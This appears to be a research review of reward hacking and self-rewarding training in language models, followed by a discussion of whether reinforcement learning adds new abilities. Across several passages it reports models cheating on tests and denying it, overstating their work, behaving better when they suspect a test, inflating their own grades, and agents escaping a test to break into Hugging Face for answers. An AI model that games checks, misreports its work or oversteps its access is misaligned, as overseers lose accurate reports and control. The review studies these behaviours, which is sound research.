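Anthropic has published some evidence from inside the network. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell. Most of the behaviour that changed was superficial,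 such as habits of style and presentation that graders happened to encourage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that awareness of a grader is not the same as reward-seeking.

The measurement also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later. These motives could lead to very different behaviour once nobody is grading.

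### What counts as a hack

Researchers disagree about which behaviour counts as wireheading. In a 2025 study, Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win at chess against a powerful program, and some edited the file recording the game to give themselves a winning position. One critic replied that editing such a file is cheating in a tournament but ordinary when someone is testing a chess program, and that the models could not be sure which situation they were in.

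The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines cheating as using a shortcut to a goal that the rules forbid or that falls outside the scope of the task. It does not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked. The denials are harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules than the cheating is, although a model may also give a poor account of what it did.

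Sometimes the grader is faulty. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of part of a widely used set of programming problems. In 18.8% of the problems OpenAI checked, the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. A model trained on such problems may be able to pass only by working out what the grader checks for and disregarding what the user asked for. Reward-seeking would then be partly a result of careless test-writing, and better tests would reduce it.

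The choice of tasks also affects how much cheating a study finds. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby files. The models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes cheating as quite common when models work for a long time on very difficult tasks. The models often don't mention the cheating in their reports, and they also oversell their work in other ways.

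In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of agents using six leading models. When the agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. This could be reward-seeking, since an accepted cheat shows what the grader will let through. But most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about acceptance, so some of the spread was probably imitation.

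### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, and news outlets soon reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that Gray Swan's reward-hacking test puts agents through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that InternetUA reported.

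| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be chance, and Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. Its definition of hacking is broad, and includes behavior that is careless and harmful but not obviously an attempt to please a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

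OpenAI is cautious about low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests. In September it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on an earlier model in the same series, and six days later it added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It added that readers should also consider the model's awareness of being evaluated and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI had recent reason for caution. In July, a group of its agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation so that they could score well on it.

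A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 shows that a model's awareness of being tested can affect measured rates of cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

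On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, though the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions falsely, which at first made it look more honest than it was. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence might also have worked as a reminder to behave, which can help even someone who already means well. Either way, the 7% figure would be a poor guide to how this model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

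Less visible cheating is good for users, whatever causes it, but it is weak evidence of less reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model will also stop cheating once it expects the grader to object. In the promise experiment, for example, when both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. Those two figures alone would make the late checkpoint seem more honest, but it broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished.

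Developers could repeat the belief experiment on a finished model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A large gap would be informative, but a small one might only mean that the new belief had not taken hold, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked. They also worry that a more capable model might notice that the belief had been planted and hide its response.

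## Models trained on their own judgements, 2024–2026

A reward-seeking model has to work out what its grader will reward. In a self-reward loop, the model is also the grader and is trained on rewards from its own judgements.

Developers train models on their own judgements because outside feedback is scarce. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) explains that human ratings are expensive and can be biased. Automatic marking needs something to mark against, such as an expert's solution to a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. If models become better than people at a subject, it will also be hard to find anyone who can mark their work.

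A model can learn from judgements it could already make, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and many attempts at a problem can together point to an answer that most single attempts miss.

### Judging, voting and confidence

In the most direct design, the model judges its own answers. Yuan and colleagues used it in 2024 to train what they called self-rewarding language models, mainly to follow open-ended instructions. Later designs for mathematics calculate the reward from the model's behaviour instead of its explicit judgements.

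*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used majority voting to train a model on test problems without showing it the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0%. But the Qwen model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

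Zhao and colleagues rewarded confidence instead, in a method called Intuitor. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Their measure, self-certainty, is higher the further these probabilities are from being equal. For one position in the answer, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the sum runs over the probability p of each. The reward is the average over all positions. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61.

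They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general model, on mathematics problems with this reward and with two others.

| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

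Rewarding the model's confidence worked almost as well for mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and it was the only reward that improved programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reward encouraged the model to reason for longer before answering.

Some of the improvement in these studies probably has little to do with mathematics. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school problems when trained for confidence. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of what it learned must have been how to answer in the expected form.

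### Why the leading answer wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. If training against one vote ran to completion, it would change the odds of the leading answer by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. A real update goes only part of the way. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds. On problem A, the right answer starts with 60% of the samples. On problem B, it starts with 30%, one wrong answer has 50%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 20%.

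| Rounds of training | A: right answer | B: leading wrong answer | B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% |

The rule corrects the model's remaining mistakes on A but removes the right answer from B. Average accuracy over the two problems rises from 45% towards 50%, and average reward rises from 55% towards 100%. Yet the model ends up with the answers that a majority vote would have given before training.

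He et al. proved that the leading answer's share approaches 100% as long as that answer keeps the lead and each update increases its share. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) reached a similar result for a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees. Unless something keeps the answers varied, the model converges from almost every starting point on whichever answer was most common at first.

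On problem B, the right answer occasionally wins the vote by chance. It beats the leading wrong answer about 14% of the time with 16 samples, but only about 3% of the time with 64. Taking more samples makes the vote more consistent, but does not make the model's most common answer any more likely to be right. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a wrong majority of this kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

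The loop therefore helps to the extent that common answers are right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a small Qwen model gave 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500. Very common answers were generally correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but moderately common answers could easily be either.

Zuo and colleagues noticed that individual rewards can be accurate even when the vote is wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial vote was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the vote was wrong, the model's attempts were so scattered that most of the wrong ones disagreed with it and rightly earned 0. They call this a "lucky hit". The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because only wrong attempts earn 1 when the vote is wrong, so training still favours a wrong answer.

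He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems to see how often training changes its preferred answer. They used a different self-reward, which favours confident predictions. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

In practice, models train on many problems at once, and they can then beat their original majority vote. In one experiment by Zuo et al., a small model's average accuracy rose to more than 20 percentage points above that of its original majority vote. Practice on one problem may help with another. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time. The most highly rewarded attempt at these problems was usually wrong, yet the model still went from wrong to right on two other problems. But those two were the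 ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

Zuo and colleagues' small model may also have improved partly for a simpler reason, which is that it learned to finish its answers within the token limit. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged over 2,300 tokens, not far below the usual limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%.

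### When training continues

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the best result from training on correct answers.

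The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 updates, then fell sharply as the self-assigned reward jumped. A model trained on correct answers kept improving. By the end, the self-rewarded model was responding to every problem with an almost random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer.

Ending every attempt at every problem with the same number is a perfect strategy under the voting rule, because every vote is then unanimous and every attempt earns 1. The votes are part of the reward channel, so the model had in effect rewritten the answer key, although it did so only by giving answers.

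He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They compared five self-rewards and tuned four settings, such as how many answers the model writes to each problem. The model eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable one they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

The form of the collapse depended on the reward. One reward multiplied together the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favoured short answers, and the model's answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores less than 0.0001. Two rewards based on average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly when the reward was majority voting or self-certainty.

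A model trained on its own judgements is less likely to collapse into giving the same answer to every problem when the training set is small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on an answer to each and its accuracy did not collapse. Once all the model's attempts at a problem agree, they receive equal rewards and the updates stop. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to everything.

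Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. The first was to decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the model's own votes agreed. The third was to have the original model vote once, before training, and use the results as a fixed answer key.

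Zhao and colleagues seem to have found that fixing the grader has the opposite effect. When a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, the model being trained learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It appended a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the grader changed along with the model. The two results are compatible because a fixed key only checks final answers, whereas the frozen grader scored everything the model wrote, giving it more to exploit.

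The fixed key works for much the same reason as decoupled feedback, since nothing the model does during training can alter it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports steadier training after separating the reward from the current policy. However, a fixed key keeps all the original model's mistakes.

Another approach is to reward variety as well as agreement. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong a pull towards equal probabilities must be to prevent collapse in their simplified model. With ten possible answers, a strength of 0.1 is enough if they start out almost equally common, but it takes about 0.28 once one answer has half the samples, so collapse is easiest to prevent early on. But a pull that treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so it can keep the right answer to problem B among the samples but cannot make it the most common. In an experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers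 prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, although a single attempt was then less likely to be right.

When a model's majority answer is wrong, correcting it takes information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward and so gains more votes, and proposes checking answers with a tool before they count. He et al. also favour outside checks that don't need people, such as running a program or verifying a proof with software. These checks don't become less accurate as the model becomes more confident.

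### Random rewards

Higher test scores are weaker evidence that self-rewards work than they seem, because some models also improve when the reward is random. Shao and colleagues made this known in 2025. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards in their study raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

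Rewards assigned at random contain no information about which answers are right. In the work-or-press system, both actions would earn the same average reward, so training would not favour pressing on average. The improvement must come from something the model could already do or from a side effect of the training method.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains from random rewards came from clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change a probability. They argued that clipping favours whatever the model already does often. This model often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics. Others replied that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. They suggested that random rewards do less harm to a strong model, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes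 clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are.

The rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's completions never matched the original text, and 2% of its answers were right.

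Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement on these, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that the chat format had been lowering the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that much of the original improvement disappeared when they tested that model without it.

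Memorised tests are a good reason not to take the Qwen results at face value, but they cannot explain every case. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards sometimes helped on newly generated problems too. They trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify it, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

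In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the training seems to have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical prompts.

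These findings matter for self-rewards because Zuo and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues both relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When given 60% of each AIME 2024 problem, this model reproduced the rest word for word about one time in five. Zuo and colleagues' smaller gains with Llama and other models are harder to explain by memorisation. Zhao and colleagues also tested random rewards in their own set-up and found that these made performance collapse, while the confidence reward improved it. Researchers should make this comparison routinely, because if a self-reward does no better than a random one, the model's judgement is not contributing to the result.

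### A model that writes its own grade

Majority voting and self-certainty give a model only indirect control over its reward. In Africa and Ting's November 2025 experiment, the model wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1, and that grade was the reward.

The work-or-press system is one case of a general result that they proved first, the wireheading dominance lemma. It has three conditions, for rewards between 0 and 1:

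1. Tampering always brings an expected reward of 1.
2. Working on the task never brings an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
3. Tampering is possible in every situation.

Under these conditions, whatever the discount γ,

value of tampering − value of working ≥ 1 − r

In the work-or-press system r is 0.6, which gives the loss of 0.4 from working once.

A model that grades itself meets all three conditions if its honest grades would average less than 1, because it can always write a 1. But the lemma applies only to the grade. An excellent summary and a page of nonsense earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the best policy can produce either.

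Africa and Ting compared three arrangements to separate the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence. In the first, an outside score set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the outside score still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. They used REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

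On summarisation, Llama's reward rose sharply while its accuracy stayed low. Self-grading left the model worse at the task and wrong about its own performance. The training method may explain this, because it adjusted the answer and the grade together, so a high grade reinforced whatever answer came before it. Once every grade was close to 1, the rewards differed too little for the model to learn from them.

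Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Decoupling the grade removed the extra inflation but left a good deal of overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may come from the measure of accuracy, which counts overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score low, even though a model that graded it highly would be roughly right.

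Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 with self-graded reward. When the grade had no effect, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suspect that models turn to inflation sooner when a task has no clear right answer, because honest work is then less certain to be rewarded.

The experiment is small, with two modest models and a form of tampering that takes no ingenuity. Africa and Ting also warn that decoupling may not be enough for a more capable model. Even if its grades never affect its reward, such a model might inflate them because people use them to decide whether to trust or release it.

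### Goblins

A feedback loop can also form by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept using goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

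OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere. One training reward, meant to encourage the personality's playful style, tended to favour answers with goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problems in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

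That reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. But as the creatures became more common in the character's answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the model's other answers. OpenAI's explanation is that training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, and the model then wrote about goblins more often. Some of its answers later became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit.

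The reward came from a signal that OpenAI had designed, and the model's own output returned as training examples, so this was not strictly a self-reward loop. The evidence for the original cause is good, because OpenAI could compare answers with and without the creatures. It is harder to tell how much the recycled examples added, because OpenAI does not report training a model without them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to keep them out. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more mentions of both, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

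## Telling learning from scoring, 2022–2026

OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins to a training reward partly because the word is easy to count. An ability is harder to trace. A model that solves more mathematics problems after training may have learned some mathematics, or it may only have learned to finish its answers within the token limit or write them in the expected form. Some models improved substantially even when their rewards were random. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that a system has learned from what it processed.

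### What understanding would involve

Philosophers usually distinguish understanding a subject from knowing many facts about it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the widely shared view that understanding means grasping how things depend on one another. This understanding lets a person handle unfamiliar cases and predict what would happen if something were different. Someone who has memorised a railway timetable can say when each train leaves, but someone who understands it can also work out which trains will run late if one breaks down.

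Beckmann and Queloz look for signs of this inside language models. The simplest is a concept, an internal pattern that responds to many descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached full strength only for that bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The pattern was therefore helping to produce the model's answers. A more demanding sign is an internal record of a changing situation, such as the position of the pieces in a game. The most demanding is a compact procedure that replaces a store of separate facts and gives the right answer in new cases.

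Some philosophers think that evidence of this kind can never be enough. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could behave exactly like an intelligent person, so behaviour alone cannot establish understanding. Looking inside the machine answers Block's objection, because a table has no concepts or procedures to find, but finding structure inside a machine does not satisfy every sceptic. An expert can pick out jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, and nobody supposes that the simulation understands them. John Searle had gone further in 1980, arguing that running a program, however well organised, is never sufficient for understanding. His example was a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and could give sensible answers without knowing any Chinese.

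Under either argument, we can still ask whether training has changed what a system can do. Even Block's table changes when someone adds a page, and we can try to find out what is on that page.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Average accuracy mixes two kinds of improvement. A trained model may solve problems that were previously out of reach, or it may solve more reliably the ones it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success,

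pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one on 60% of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is fifteen times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants one answer. But the base model does better when both get 35 or more attempts. The trained model can't do anything that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could.

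Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared several base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained on rewards for correct final answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

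On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, but the solutions looked like ones the base model might well have written. They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat the base model however many attempts each had.

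Lucky guesses can seriously inflate pass@k scores in mathematics. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand attempts. It would score 23% with 256 attempts per problem and 64% with 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the base model rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for five out of six such problems on AIME 2024, after setting aside an ambiguous case, and for 24 out of 25 in a set of school problems.

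### Checking the reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought luck accounted for more correct answers than this. When only the answer had to be correct, Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with its trained version given enough attempts. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

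On Minerva, however, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure, and on two easier sets the base model needed only a few attempts anyway. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its hardest decisions by hand. The judging model had been trained on a reasoning model's solutions, so it may have favoured solutions written in that style.

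They also explained how rewarding only correct answers can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed half reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6. Sound solutions get 0.3 more than that on average and flawed ones 0.3 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer just as often, both kinds of solution get the same average reward, and training can do little to improve the reasoning. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

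*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that released many of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study, had reported that reinforcement learning kept a model 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts. Whether the base model catches up evidently depends on the choice of model, problems and number of attempts.

### Problems the base model never solves

A problem that the base model cannot solve would be a clearer test, but ordinary training gets no signal from it because every attempt receives the same reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a family of these methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

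Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to get around this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, into a new programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions in it before. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the 100 test problems in one family, with 128 attempts at each. A model with even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would have solved about 12 of them on average.

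The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 updates, when programs that passed every test were still extremely rare. The researchers then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more updates, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. This result is good evidence of a new ability. It is also consistent with the proof, because partial credit made the rewards unequal before any program was fully correct.

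Anyone who stopped after 400 of those updates would have concluded that the model could not learn the task. Sun and colleagues also tested models on writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models could manage harder versions and some new combinations of skills, but they usually failed when a problem called for an entirely different idea.

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from their choice of tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model's earlier training had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably do. The mathematics tests in Yue and colleagues' study do not meet the first condition, since base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics.

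New abilities also seem to depend on old ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models had to combine facts about invented people from their training with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught this only to models that had already mastered both parts separately. Models that learned the combined task directly from examples got 90% right on familiar facts and 18% on new ones. But mastering the parts is not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models had to practise chains of list operations to carry them out well, and that practising single operations, such as inserting or deleting a number, did not teach them to do so.

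*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why improving an existing skill can look like gaining a new one. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. Given 256 attempts (pass@256), the model was almost certain to fail before training and is almost certain to succeed at least once afterward, although it learned no new kind of step. I think whether this counts as a new ability is mostly a matter of wording.

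### How much of the gain is new?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argued that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 1, so more training on it cannot raise the score. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, which may cause it to fail on other problems.

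Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. A few of the gains may be chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

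When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This training never rewarded success and only made the failed attempts less likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the improvement was at most 0.4 percentage points.

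In *Steepest Paths First* (November 2026), Lin, Fang and Yan tried to measure how much of the improvement came from habits the model already had. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with a prompt that discouraged it from thinking before answering. They used the base model's own ungraded answers to find the direction in which a small change to its parameters would most affect what it wrote. Moving the parameters in this direction raised accuracy on new problems by 13.8 percentage points and made the answers more than four times as long. Reward still played a small part, because the researchers chose the size of the step by looking at a model trained with reward.

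Forty updates of ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 26.4 points on average. Lin and colleagues kept only the part of the change that lay along six such directions and still got about 60% of the improvement. This fits the random-reward results, which also suggested that training can bring out existing habits. The other 40% of the improvement seems different. It came from small changes spread over many parameters, and these also made the model better at recovering from mistakes the researchers planted in its working. Even so, much of the later training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

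*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that reinforcement learning without outside exploration mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce. The clearest recent exception is a model that writes formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the model solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version never did and failed on only one that the starting version had solved. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, but the trained model had few problems left to solve.

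The strongest AI systems have meanwhile moved beyond benchmark problems and proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A long proof that passes checking is unlikely to be a lucky guess, and an open conjecture has no earlier proof to memorise.

Such a proof shows what the whole system could do, but not what reward contributed. The system also had its earlier training on text, a great deal of computing power and, in some cases, guidance from mathematicians. To isolate the effect of reward, someone would have to test the same model without reinforcement learning, giving it the same help and number of attempts.

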